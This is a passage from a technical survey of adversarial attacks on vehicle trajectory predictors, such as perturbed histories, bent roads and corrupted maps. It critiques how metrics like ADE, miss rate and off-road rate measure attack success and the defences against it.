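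Zhang and colleagues also limited how the perturbed vehicle could move. For each dataset, they computed the mean and standard deviation of speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each acceleration changes. A perturbed path had to stay within three standard deviations of each mean. If the path broke any limit, the attack scaled down the whole perturbation until the path met them all. Cao and colleagues later objected that a real vehicle still could not follow some of the resulting paths.

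| Dataset | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration along / across (m/s²) | Its rate of change along / across (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apolloscape | 21.1 | 9.9 / 1.9 | 16.8 / 3.2 |
| NGSIM | 20.8 | 1.5 / 0.6 | 2.0 / 0.9 |
| nuScenes | 17.2 | 2.6 / 0.9 | 3.9 / 1.1 |

These limits can be much tighter than the 1-metre budget. Suppose a car drives at a steady speed and an attack moves only one of its positions forward by $\delta$ metres. With positions half a second apart, the rate of change of acceleration computed from them shifts by up to $3\delta / 0.5^3 = 24\delta$. The limit then allows a shift in position of 0.16 m on nuScenes and 0.70 m on Apolloscape. An attack can move a position further if it also moves the neighbouring ones, but the same 1-metre budget gives it more freedom on Apolloscape. This may partly explain why all three predictors had their largest percentage increases in error there.

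### Four signed deviations

An attacker who wants a self-driving car to brake for an imaginary lane change needs the forecast to move towards that car's lane. ADE rises equally if the forecast moves the other way. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear. In the notation used for ADE,

$$D_r = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (\hat{y}_t - y_t) \cdot r_t$$

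where $r_t$ is a unit vector pointing in the chosen direction, relative to the vehicle's true direction of travel at step $t$. The product keeps only the part of the error that lies in that direction. Zhang and colleagues take the direction of travel from the step between one true position and the next, so the formula gives no direction for a vehicle that is standing still.

For any single forecast, the rightward deviation is the negative of the leftward one, and likewise for front and rear. The four measures give separate results under attack only because Zhang and colleagues ran a separate attack to maximise each. They also ran one each to maximise ADE and FDE, for a total of six attacks per scenario.

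A forecast can have a large ADE and no leftward deviation. Suppose a car drives straight ahead for six steps and the forecast is 5 m behind it at every step. The ADE and the rearward deviation are both 5 m, but the leftward deviation is zero. Now suppose the forecast is level with the car but 3 m to its left for three steps and 3 m to its right for the next three. The ADE is 3 m, but the leftward deviation is (3 × 3 − 3 × 3) / 6 = 0, and the rightward, forward and rearward deviations are also zero. This forecast swerves from one neighbouring lane to the other and would be a miss under both the nuScenes and the Argoverse rules.

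The study's results include a case like the 5 m example. On unmodified NGSIM data, GRIP++ had an ADE of 7.29 m and a rearward deviation of 5.30 m, but a leftward deviation of only −0.175 m. Errors also cancel between scenarios, because each published figure is an average over 100 scenarios. GRIP++'s clean leftward deviation on Apolloscape was −0.01 m, which shows that its errors to the left and right balanced, whatever their size, so the increase to 2.65 m under attack does not mean that its errors grew two-hundredfold.

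Directional attacks have since become a standard option. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) lists them alongside attacks that maximise distance error, steer the forecast to a chosen path or make the predictor forecast a collision.

### How much the error rose

Zhang and colleagues summarise the effect as an increase in prediction error of around 150%. More exactly, they give average increases of 167% for ADE and 150% for FDE. The ADE figures, in metres before and after the attack, vary widely:

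| Predictor | Apolloscape | NGSIM | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | 1.97 → 7.14 | 7.29 → 9.24 | 5.46 → 8.32 |
| FQA | 2.37 → 5.64 | 5.44 → 7.05 | 5.28 → 7.83 |
| Trajectron++, no map | 1.31 → 7.11 | 2.31 → 9.64 | 5.31 → 8.73 |
| Trajectron++, map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

The average increase in error depends on how it is calculated. The ten percentage increases in this table average 153%, slightly below the 167% in the text. But the mean error across the ten combinations rises by only 97%, from 3.9 to 7.8 m. Averaging percentages gives more weight to predictors that started with a small error, such as Trajectron++ on Apolloscape.

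On Apolloscape, Trajectron++ had the lowest error on clean data, but FQA had the lowest error under attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute FQA's result to its reliance on the last two observed positions, which makes changes to the earlier ones ineffective.

Zhang et al. also conclude that a map makes a predictor more robust. Under attack, Trajectron++ did have a lower ADE with the map (6.81 m) than without it (8.73 m). But the attack raised ADE to 2.5 times its clean value with the map, compared with 1.6 times without it. The attack that pushed forecasts to the left moved them about 2.1 m in both versions.

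### Half a lane as a failure threshold

Zhang and colleagues judged that a deviation of more than half a lane's width, about 1.85 m, would probably affect the self-driving car's decisions. They found that 62.2% of attacks exceeded it. For attacks in direction $r$ on $N$ cases, the share is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, D_r^{(n)} > 1.85 \text{ m} \,\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Like the miss rate, this is the share of cases in which an error passes a fixed limit. However, the error is an average over the whole forecast and counts only in one direction, whereas the miss rate uses the largest or the final distance in any direction.

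The same forecast can therefore count under one rate and not the other. If a twelve-step forecast drifts evenly to the left and ends 3 m off, its average deviation is 1.63 m, which is below half a lane, but it is a miss under a 2 m rule. An even drift passes the half-lane threshold only if it reaches about 3.4 m by the last step, which fits Zhang and colleagues' expectation that a forecast past the threshold probably ends in another lane. A forecast that stays 1.9 m to the left of the car throughout passes the half-lane threshold but is not a miss.

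On Apolloscape, the attacks moved forecasts by an average of 2.49 m sideways and 6.31 m lengthwise, compared with 2.03 m and 3.84 m for all the datasets together. But only 53.6% of the Apolloscape deviations exceeded the threshold of half a lane, compared with 62.2% overall. The lower share suggests that a minority of very large deviations raised the Apolloscape averages.

Tighter conditions reduced the share of deviations that exceeded half a lane. On Apolloscape, the share was 27% with a perturbation budget of 0.2 m instead of 1 m. Zhang and colleagues also required one perturbed path to mislead every forecast over three seconds, since a real predictor runs again at each time step, and the share was then 22%.

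The 62.2% figure has two weaknesses as a failure rate. First, its threshold of half a lane's width (1.85 m) is sensible for sideways errors but means little for lengthwise ones, since a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about an eighth of a second. Second, Zhang and colleagues do not break the figure down by direction. *DTP-Attack*, which reuses their four deviations, sets separate thresholds of 2 m sideways and 3 m lengthwise.

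The other weakness is that it has no clean rate for comparison. On NGSIM, GRIP++'s forecasts were on average 5.30 m too far back before any attack, and the rearward attack raised this only to 5.85 m. Many of those cases would exceed 1.85 m without an attack. The forward attack reduced the average lag to 3.76 m, making the forecasts more accurate along the direction of travel.

*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023) handles the baseline better. It compares the attacked model's error with a clean model's on each sample, and counts a success only if the increase passes a threshold. It justifies that threshold with the same lane and car widths that Zhang and colleagues used for their budget, so "1 metre" in this literature can mean either the largest change allowed to the input or the smallest increase in error that counts as a success.

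Directional deviation measures the direction of an error within the road, which neither the miss rate nor the off-road rate does. But it doesn't use the road layout, so a prediction that is off by 2 m to the right may be in the next lane or on the pavement. Zhang and colleagues could have computed a miss rate on all three datasets, but an off-road rate only on nuScenes.

### What the self-driving car would do

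Zhang and colleagues worked through three cases on Apolloscape with GRIP++, each with a perturbation lasting three seconds.

In one case, a vehicle drives alongside the self-driving car, and a perturbation of at most 0.5 m raises the forecast's leftward deviation from 0.18 to 1.27 m, so the forecast crosses the self-driving car's path. Under the planning rules of Baidu's open-source Apollo software, the car would try to stop before the crossing point. This would require a deceleration of 12 m/s², which exceeds the software's limit for normal driving.

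The supplement by Zhang and colleagues describes the other two, both with a 1-metre budget. In one, a vehicle is moving into the self-driving car's lane, and the attack hides this by raising the rightward deviation from 0.61 to 1.22 m. The car recognises the lane change 2.5 seconds late. In the other, the attack raises the rearward deviation from 0.22 to 2.99 m, so a vehicle about 10 m ahead appears to brake and the planner slows down.

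Only the fake braking exceeds the 1.85 m threshold. The fake lane change and the hidden lane change would both count as failed attacks, although each could cause a hard brake or a rear-end collision. Three hand-picked cases cannot show how common this is, but they show that dangerous errors can fall below the threshold. The consequences in these cases are calculated from what the planner would do, but Zhang and colleagues separately ran Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator, where a fake lane change made the car brake.

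A more direct approach is to measure how the attack changes the self-driving car's own plan. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) compares the planned path with and without the attack, and counts a sideways change of more than 1 m as a lane change.

### Reducing the error under attack

Perturbed paths tend to change acceleration often, which is rare in normal driving. Zhang and colleagues based two defences on this: they added random perturbations to half of the training paths, and they smoothed every path by averaging each position with its two neighbours. Together, the defences reduced the error under attack by 28% according to the paper's introduction, or 26% according to its results section, and raised the error without an attack by 11%. These figures are averages of the six measures on Apolloscape, against an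 attacker who knows about the defences.

Smoothing without retraining worked less well. It cut the attacked error by 13% but raised the clean error by 28%, because the predictor had not been trained on smoothed paths. Smoothing only the paths that a detector flagged cut the attacked error by 12% and raised the clean error by 6%. The detector flagged 88% of the perturbed paths and 27% of the normal ones.

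The average reduction is a poor guide to individual cases. In the fake lane change, the defence reduced the deviation by 28%, from 1.27 to 0.91 m, which halved the braking needed to 6 m/s². The defence did not help in the hidden lane change, because the perturbed path was already smooth. Zhang and colleagues do not report what share of attacks still caused deviations of more than half a lane with the defences in place.

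## Changing the road layout: hard and soft off-road rates

Zhang and colleagues changed a vehicle's past motion but not the road. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) instead bent the road a few metres ahead of a vehicle in recorded Argoverse scenes and checked whether the forecast followed the bend. Later papers call this test Scene Attack. In about two thirds of the scenes, the test found a bend that sent LaneGCN's forecast off the road.

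### How Scene Attack bends a road

Scene Attack places the target vehicle at the origin, facing along the x-axis. It then moves each point of the map sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead the point lies:

$$\tilde{s} = (s_x,\; s_y + f(s_x - b))$$

The function $f$ is zero for negative values, so the road stays the same up to a distance $b$ ahead of the vehicle, which Bahari and colleagues set at 5 m. The formula also moves any other vehicles on the bent stretch. The target vehicle's own past positions lie behind it and stay where they were. There are three choices of $f$:

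- A single turn uses $f(x) = \alpha_2 x^{\alpha_3}$ for the first $\alpha_1$ metres, after which the road runs straight at whatever angle it has reached.
- A double turn subtracts a second copy of the same turn that starts $\beta_2$ metres later, which brings the road back to its original direction.
- A ripple uses $f(x) = \gamma_1(1 - \cos(2\pi\gamma_2 x))$, which makes the road weave from side to side.

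The paper's illustrations use $\alpha = (10, 0.002, 3)$. This single turn moves the road 2 m sideways over 10 m, after which it runs at about 31° to its original direction. The double turn leaves the road parallel to its original path but 6 m to the side. The ripple moves the road 12 m to one side and back every 59 m.

A car going too fast would slide off such a bend, so Bahari and colleagues also limit its speed:

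$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

Here $R$ is the smallest radius anywhere on the new road, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, which Scene Attack sets at 0.7. If the vehicle's recorded history is faster than $v_{\max}$, Scene Attack slows it down, so for fast vehicles the test changes the history as well as the map. The single turn above has a smallest radius of about 12.7 m, which gives a limit of 9.3 m/s, or 34 km/h.

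The search is a black-box attack that tries different shapes of bend over 60 iterations on each scene. It keeps the layout with the lowest value of $(1 - m)^2$, where $m$ is the share of forecast points off the altered road, so it picks the layout that puts the most points off the road.

### The two rates and the main results

Bahari and colleagues score one mode per scene. The hard off-road rate (HOR) is the share of scenes in which at least one point of that mode is off the road. The soft off-road rate (SOR) is the share of its points that are off the road, averaged over scenes. If $o_{n,t}$ is 1 when point $t$ in scene $n$ is off the road and 0 otherwise, then

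$$\text{HOR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{t}\, o_{n,t}, \qquad \text{SOR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} o_{n,t}$$

The search maximises the number of off-road points, so it selects a layout with one off-road point over a layout with none. The hard rate under attack is therefore the share of scenes in which at least one of the layouts tried made the predictor put a point off the road.

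The study tested three neural predictors and a rule-based lane follower. The table gives soft and hard off-road rates in percent. The last column shows results when the search could choose among all three kinds of bend.

| Predictor | Original | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0 / 1 | 8 / 40 | 19 / 60 | 21 / 62 | 23 / 66 |
| WIMP | 0 / 1 | 13 / 46 | 14 / 50 | 20 / 58 | 22 / 63 |
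| DATF | 1 / 2 | 37 / 77 | 36 / 76 | 42 / 80 | 43 / 82 |
| Lane follower | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Dividing the soft rate by the hard rate gives the average share of points that are off the road in failed scenes. This is 35% for LaneGCN, or about 10 of the 30 points in an Argoverse forecast, and 52% for DATF. Most failures involve more than one off-road point, which the hard rate alone does not show.

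The predictors also share much of this weakness. On scenes the search chose because LaneGCN failed on them, the hard off-road rate was 82% for DATF and 61% for WIMP, almost as high as on the scenes it chose for each of those predictors.

Both rates depend on the search method. Bahari and colleagues also tried three more sophisticated methods, which searched a continuous range of shapes instead of a fixed list. These found failures for LaneGCN in 40 to 45% of scenes, while the simple search found them in 66%.

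The rates also depend on which scenes are sampled. Changing the road layout can almost never send the forecast for a stationary car off the road. When Bahari and colleagues removed such trivial scenes, the hard rate rose to 81% for LaneGCN, 82% for WIMP and 99% for DATF. Removing scenes that never fail should raise the soft and hard rates by the same factor. But on single turns, LaneGCN's soft rate nearly tripled, from 8 to 23%, while its hard rate rose only from 40 to 65%, so something else must also have differed between the two sets of results.

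### What the lane follower shows

A high off-road rate would mean little if no car could stay on the altered road. As a control, the lane follower steers a simulated car along the centre of the lane, within limits on how a car can move. It stayed on the road in practically every scene. Even if the lane follower is a poor predictor, this shows that a car in those scenes could stay on the road from the same starting point at the same speed.

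The speed limit contributes to this result. Bahari and colleagues separately examined scenes where the vehicle had originally been going too fast for the bend. The lane follower left the road in 1% of these scenes with the limit and 3% without it, while LaneGCN left the road in 85% with the limit and 92% without it.

However, the lane follower shows only that a car could take the bend at that speed, not that a driver would. A friction value of 0.7 permits a sideways acceleration of 6.9 m/s². Zhang and colleagues derived far lower limits from recorded traffic, 1.9 m/s² on Apolloscape and 0.9 m/s² on nuScenes. A driver who kept to 1.9 m/s² would take the 12.7 m bend at about 18 km/h instead of 34 km/h.

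A car still doing 34 km/h only 5 m before that bend therefore looks as if it will not turn, so it is somewhat reasonable for a predictor trained on ordinary traffic to forecast that it won't. The forecast is still bad, since cars rarely drive off the road, but a lower speed limit would make the test fairer.

Bahari and colleagues also checked whether roads like their altered ones exist. They took 20,000 map squares, each 200 m across, from each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico, and retrieved the ones most similar to the generated scenes. LaneGCN's forecasts left the road in some of these locations as well. The paper gives individual examples but no failure rate, so it shows that such failures occur on real roads but not how often.

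### Map noise and the choice of mode

The off-road rate was slightly above zero even on the original scenes. Bahari and colleagues found that more than 90% of these cases came from errors in the dataset's map of the drivable area. The forecast was on the real road, but the map showed the road's edge in the wrong place. Because of such errors, even a perfect predictor would have an off-road rate above zero.

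A floor of about 1% makes little difference to a rate of 66%, but it matters when two defended predictors have rates of 1% and 2%. The floor can also be much higher. *Path Diffuser* (Lee, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) used Scene Attack to test models that generate artificial traffic, and counted a path as off-road if it went more than 4 m from the centreline. By that definition, 5.49% of the recorded human drives were off-road.

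One of the models that Lee and colleagues tested had an off-road rate of 4.98% on the altered roads, the lowest of any model and lower than the human drivers' rate. But most of its vehicles were hardly moving, and its final positions were on average 23 m from the true ones. An off-road rate below that of real driving is therefore a reason to check the other measures.

The second caution is that Bahari and colleagues did not choose which mode to score in the same way for every model. They scored the most probable mode for LaneGCN, which gives a probability for each mode, and the mode closest to the true future for DATF and WIMP, which give no probabilities.

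Picking the mode closest to the true future could push the off-road rates in either direction. If the true future bends with the road, the closest mode is more likely to stay on the road, so the rate is lower than for a typical mode. If the true future is the original recording, the closest mode may run straight off the bend, which would raise the rate. WIMP's 63% and LaneGCN's 66% therefore don't show that the two predictors are about equally robust.

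### Why the miss rate does not fit a bent road

If the single turn described above is added in front of a car that was recorded driving straight ahead at 9.3 m/s for three seconds, the recorded path still ends 28 m ahead, but the centre of the lane at that distance is now 9.8 m to the side. The miss rate counts a forecast that matches the recording exactly as a hit, although it ends well off the road, and counts a forecast that follows the bend at the same speed as a miss, because it ends nearly 9 m from the recorded position. The off-road rate correctly counts only the first forecast as a failure.

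Hallgarten and colleagues made their substitute futures by applying the same formula to the recorded path as to the road, and reduced the speed where the bend required it. They acknowledge that this adds uncertainty to every measure that relies on these futures.

Hallgarten and colleagues used these substitute futures to test a wrapper around an existing predictor. The wrapper describes each position by its distance along a lane and its offset from the lane's centre (a Frenet frame), so the predictor receives a bent road as a straight one. The wrapper then converts the forecast back to ordinary coordinates. For each kind of bend, they tried both directions and reported the worse result. The ranges below cover the three kinds of bend, with six modes per forecast.

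| Predictor | Off-road probability | Miss rate, most probable mode |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 38.2–63.9% | 93.9–96.2% |
| LaneGCN with wrapper | 2.9–3.5% | 70.3–85.6% |
| MultiPath++ | 65.5–72.9% | 96.3–97.9% |
| MultiPath++ with wrapper | 3.5–3.7% | 78.5–88.0% |

The wrapper cut the off-road probability by more than 90%, but the miss rate stayed above 70%. Some of these misses are real errors, because the wrapped predictors missed 54 to 60% of the time by this measure even on the original scenes. Others may come from the substitute futures.

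The bending formula moves points sideways and leaves their distance ahead unchanged, which makes the path longer. On the 31° stretch of the single turn, a car that drove at a steady 8 m/s in the recording has to cover 17% more ground in the same time, so it appears to speed up. After three seconds, the substitute future is about 1.8 m further along the road than a car that kept to 8 m/s would be. A forecast that followed the bend perfectly at a steady speed would therefore be off by nearly the full 2 m allowance. This does not affect the off-road rate, which does not depend on how far along the road the forecast is.

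### Training predictors to stay on the road

Bahari and colleagues suspect that predictors rely on the vehicle's past motion because, in most recorded scenes, it already reveals where the vehicle is going. A predictor can then do well in training without making much use of the map. Hallgarten and colleagues tested a simple remedy by training LaneGCN with no motion history, but this did not make it use the map properly. On double turns, its off-road probability was 68.6%, slightly worse than the normal version's 63.9%.

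Training on altered roads worked better. Bahari and colleagues trained LaneGCN for ten more passes through a mix of original and generated scenes. The table shows the soft and hard off-road rates, in percent, before and after this fine-tuning at different bend strengths. The bends illustrated above have a strength of 6.

| Strength of bend | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 7 |
| 3 | 12 / 35 | 6 / 21 |
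| 5 | 19 / 49 | 10 / 30 |
| 7 | 22 / 58 | 13 / 38 |
| 9 (full) | 23 / 66 | 14 / 46 |

At full strength, the paper reports that fine-tuning reduced the soft off-road rate by a relative 40% (9 percentage points) and the hard off-road rate by a relative 30% (20 percentage points). The fine-tuned predictor still left the road in nearly half the scenes, even though it had trained on the same three kinds of bend. Its average error on the original scenes stayed at 1.35 m.

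Rahimi and Alahi (2024), in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, changed the training objective instead. Standard training corrects only the mode closest to the true future, so the others can leave the road without penalty. Their off-road loss penalises every mode. With $M$ modes it is

$$\text{Offroad} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(\phi(\hat{y}^{(i)}_t) + m,\; 0\big)$$

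where $\phi$ is the distance to the edge of the drivable area, positive outside it and negative inside, and $m$ is here a safety margin. They used the same quantity to report results on Scene Attack:

| Predictor and dataset | Original, standard training | Altered, standard training | Altered, with off-road loss | Altered, with all three losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobots, nuScenes | 1.93 | 4.69 | 3.34 | 3.09 |
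| Autobots, Argoverse 2 | 0.30 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 0.80 |
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 2.73 | 8.89 | 7.41 | 6.93 |
| Wayformer, Argoverse 2 | 0.68 | 4.16 | 1.69 | 3.53 |

(The other two losses reward forecasts for following the direction of traffic and for differing from one another.)

These figures are in metres, not percentages, because the formula adds up distances over all the time steps. A value of 8.89 could come from six modes that are each slightly off the road or from one that is far off it. Points on the road but within the margin also add to the total. Readers therefore cannot convert these results into hard or soft rates, or compare them with LaneGCN's 23 / 66. The figures are also averages over the different bends and strengths, whereas Bahari and colleagues reported the worst layout they found for each scene.

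Rahimi and Alahi report an average reduction of 37% on altered scenes. This matches the table only if one takes the better of the two new versions in each row. The average reduction is 30% with the off-road loss alone and 26% with all three losses together.

Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, built the constraint into the predictor. Their version of the HPTR predictor finds the left and right edges of every route the vehicle may legally take, then forecasts a path as a weighted average of the two edges, which keeps the path between them. On 100 Argoverse 2 scenes under Scene Attack, the original HPTR had a soft off-road rate of 26.18% and a hard off-road rate of 66.0%. The new version reduced these to 0.325% and 1.0%. Small errors in smoothing the edges caused the remaining failures.

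The 66% appears to measure something different from LaneGCN's hard rate, although the two numbers match. Abouelazm and colleagues seem to count all six modes separately, while Bahari and colleagues count scenes and score one mode in each. On the original scenes, the new version has a hard rate of 0.1667%, or one in 600. That is too small to be a share of 100 scenes, but 100 scenes with six modes each make 600 trajectories.

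The constraint also raised the miss rate on ordinary scenes from 26 to 30%. Both versions missed every left U-turn, a maneuver that did not occur in the training data, but the new version's closest mode ended 3.8 m from the true position on average, compared with 20.2 m for the original.

### Corrupting the map instead of the road

Scene Attack changes the road and gives the predictor a correct map of it. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues instead left the road unchanged and gave the predictor a slightly wrong map, assuming that an attacker could tamper with the server from which the car downloads it. Other drivers still follow the real road, so the recorded future remains valid and can be used to compute the miss rate. The off-road rate also works, as long as researchers check the forecasts against the true map. On the corrupted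 map, a forecast that follows a false lane would count as on the road.

Zheng and colleagues reported neither rate. They tested four predictors on nuScenes and scored the closest of ten modes by ADE and FDE. For two predictors that take the map as an image, one attack changed each pixel by at most 3% of its range, and another changed up to 50 of the 10,000 pixels completely. For the two that take it as a set of points along lanes, the attack moved each coordinate by up to 1 m. Averaged over the attacks on each predictor, errors rose by 29% (ADE for LaPred) to 110% (FDE for PGP).

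The strongest attack on PGP raised the mean FDE from 1.55 to 3.58 m. Some of the attacks produced false lane changes, which a miss rate would often have counted but an off-road rate would not.

Two simple defences helped in a smaller test on ten scenarios. Filtering out small specks in the map image lowered Trajectron++'s FDE under attack from 5.02 to 2.75 m, close to its clean value of 2.64 m. Smoothing the lane points helped PGP less, lowering its FDE under attack from 3.05 to 2.36 m, against a clean value of 1.23 m. Zheng and colleagues did not report an attack designed to get past either defence.

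Newer studies attack the maps that a car builds from its own cameras, so the attacker needs no access to a server. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used bright lights or printed patches at the roadside to distort these maps at forks and turns (*Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*). *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) looks for shadows and wet surfaces that have a similar effect, and *TwinIR* (2026) tries to distort a chosen road edge from as few roadside positions as possible.

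Lou and colleagues measured the attack's effect with the unsafe planned trajectory rate, the share of frames in which any path planned for the self-driving car crosses the true edge of the road. This is an off-road test of the car's own plan rather than of a forecast for another vehicle. In 100 nuScenes frames with asymmetric roads, the rate rose from 10% without an attack to 27% with a light where the attack placed it. A light in a random position raised the rate to 22%, so most of the increase came from the glare rather than the choice of position.

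The map's average precision, a standard measure of its accuracy, fell only from 47.1% to 44.4% in the same attack. In a second attack, which made turns look like straight road, the planner failed to find a path to at least one of its goals in 44% of frames, compared with 27% without an attack. The unsafe rate does not count those failures, because they produce no path that could cross the edge of the road.

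## AdvDO: attacks that a real vehicle could drive

In AdvDO, Cao and colleagues went back to perturbing a vehicle's past positions, but allowed only paths that a real car could drive. They also reported the miss rate and off-road rate alongside ADE and FDE. They considered the distance errors too coarse for judging an attack, because they describe the average case and don't measure how a wrong forecast affects the planner. A large ADE does not by itself mean a collision. *DTP-Attack*, from 2026, still reports the same four measures.

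The strongest version of AdvDO roughly doubled the off-road rate of every predictor in the study. Which predictor it damaged more depends on whether one measures the damage by ADE or by miss rate and off-road rate.

### Perturbing the controls instead of the positions

Cao and colleagues argue that limits based on dataset statistics, like those of Zhang and colleagues, are too loose, because the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can reach. This does not match the limits Zhang and colleagues published for nuScenes, which allowed only 2.6 m/s² along the road.

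Those limits restrict turning less effectively. A car at speed $v$ on a bend of radius $R$ has a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R$, so a limit of 0.9 m/s² lets a car at 1 m/s turn with a radius of 1.1 m, while an ordinary car needs about 5 m. Positions half a second apart also give only a rough estimate of how sharply a car is turning.

AdvDO therefore changes the car's controls and computes the positions from them. The controls at step $t$ are the acceleration $a_t$ and the curvature $\kappa_t$, which is one divided by the turning radius and depends on the steering angle. Cao, Xiao and colleagues, in the paper's *Supplementary Material*, use a simple vehicle model (the kinematic bicycle model) for speed $v$, heading $\theta$ and position $(x, y)$. If $\Delta v$ is the change in speed over one time step of length $\Delta t$, and likewise for the heading and position, the model is

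$$\frac{\Delta v}{\Delta t} = a_t, \qquad \frac{\Delta \theta}{\Delta t} = \kappa_t v_t, \qquad \frac{(\Delta x,\, \Delta y)}{\Delta t} = v_t\,(\cos\theta_t,\, \sin\theta_t)$$

The attack has two stages. The first reconstructs a smooth, finely spaced path from the four recorded positions. It joins the positions with straight lines, then adjusts the controls until the path passes close to them and respects a car's physical limits. The second stage changes the controls over 30 rounds, within fixed bounds, to push the forecast as far as possible from the true future. Penalties discourage paths that come close to other vehicles or stray from the original path.

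The penalty for straying has a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of 1 m, but it works differently from the 1-metre budget of Zhang and colleagues. For a distance $d$ from the original path it is

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} - \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\right) + 0.5$$

This penalty grows steadily from zero, with no jump at 1 m. Cao and colleagues give it a weight of 0.1, so about 0.09 m of extra forecast error offsets the added penalty for moving from 1 m to 2 m away. The formula therefore doesn't prevent a perturbation from exceeding 1 m.

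In practice the perturbations seem to have been much smaller. The supplement reports the Fréchet distance, roughly the largest gap between two paths followed together from start to end. It was 0.14 for AdvDO's strongest version and 0.25 for the attack of Zhang and colleagues, presumably in metres.

The strongest version, Opt-init, fixes the car's position, speed and heading at the start of the history and lets them change afterwards. The other version, Opt-end, fixes them at the present moment, so the car's current position matches the recording exactly.

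### Predictors, data and missing settings

The study tested two predictors, each with and without a map. Trajectron++ models a vehicle's own motion and its interactions with others in separate parts of the network. AgentFormer models them together, so one vehicle's state at one time can directly affect another's state at a different time. Cao and colleagues suspected that modeling them together improves predictions on ordinary data but gives an attacker more to exploit.

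AdvDO uses all 150 nuScenes validation scenes, with the usual two seconds of history and six seconds of forecast. The attack is white-box, and the attacker also knows the true future of every road user.

AdvDO and its supplement do not state how many modes were scored, what distance counts as a miss, or what the off-road rate counts. The paper says only that it uses the metrics of the nuScenes prediction challenge, which implies a 2 m miss threshold applied at every step and an off-road rate that counts whole trajectories.

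Cao and colleagues probably used five modes, because their clean results are close to published five-mode results. For AgentFormer with a map, they report a clean ADE of 1.83 m and FDE of 3.81 m. *AgentFormer* (Yuan, Weng and colleagues, 2021) reports 1.86 m and 3.89 m with five modes, and 1.45 m and 2.86 m with ten. For Trajectron++ with a map, Cao and colleagues report a clean ADE of 1.88 m, the same as the five-mode figure that Yuan and colleagues list.

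### The main results

The table gives each metric on clean data and under Opt-init.

| Predictor | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Miss rate (%) | Off-road rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, map | 1.83 → 3.39 | 3.81 → 5.75 | 28.2 → 44.0 | 4.7 → 10.4 |
| AgentFormer, no map | 2.20 → 3.81 | 4.82 → 6.01 | 35.0 → 49.8 | 7.3 → 13.3 |
| Trajectron++, map | 1.88 → 3.20 | 4.10 → 8.56 | 35.1 → 57.2 | 7.9 → 15.9 |
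| Trajectron++, no map | 2.10 → 3.58 | 5.00 → 9.36 | 41.1 → 76.8 | 9.6 → 17.8 |

The paper's abstract reports an increase of more than 50%, which holds for each metric averaged over the four predictors but not for every individual result. For AgentFormer without a map, FDE rose by 25% and miss rate by 42%.

AgentFormer's off-road rate with a map had the largest relative increase, 121%, though it rose only from 4.7% to 10.4%. The miss rate of Trajectron++ without a map had the largest change in percentage points. It rose by 36 points, so the attack turned more than a third of all cases from hits into misses.

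Miss rates were higher in scenes with faster traffic, where position errors are larger. Perturbations designed against a predictor with a map kept at least 77% of their effect on the same predictor without a map, and vice versa, so an attacker may not need access to the exact model in the car.

### Where ADE and the rates disagree

Under Opt-init, AgentFormer with maps has a worse ADE than Trajectron++ with maps (3.39 m against 3.20 m), but a better FDE (5.75 m against 8.56 m), miss rate (44.0% against 57.2%) and off-road rate (10.4% against 15.9%). The two predictors without maps show the same pattern.

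A partial explanation is that AgentFormer missed less often than Trajectron++ but probably had larger average errors when it did miss. If a miss means that every scored mode is 2 m or more off at some step, then every hit has an ADE below 2 m. The published averages then imply a mean ADE between 5.2 and 7.7 m for AgentFormer's misses, and between 4.1 and 5.6 m for those of Trajectron++.

The two models' errors also differ in timing. When an error grows evenly from zero, the FDE is about 1.8 times the ADE. Under attack, the ratio is 1.7 for AgentFormer and 2.7 for Trajectron++, so the errors of Trajectron++ build up late in the forecast. For the same average, a late error reaches a higher peak, so it is more likely to exceed 2 m and perhaps to take the predicted path off the road.

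FDE and the two rates do not always rank predictors the same way. On clean data, AgentFormer without a map has a worse ADE and FDE than Trajectron++ with one (2.20 and 4.82 m against 1.88 and 4.10 m). But their miss rates are nearly equal, at 35.0% and 35.1%, and AgentFormer's off-road rate is slightly lower.

The metrics can also rank attacks differently. These are the results for Trajectron++ with a map, where "search" is the attack of Zhang and colleagues:

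| Attack | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Miss rate (%) | Off-road rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.88 | 4.10 | 35.1 | 7.9 |
| search | 2.53 | 5.03 | 44.4 | 9.4 |
| Opt-end | 2.48 | 5.57 | 47.5 | 11.3 |
| Opt-init | 3.20 | 8.56 | 57.2 | 15.9 |

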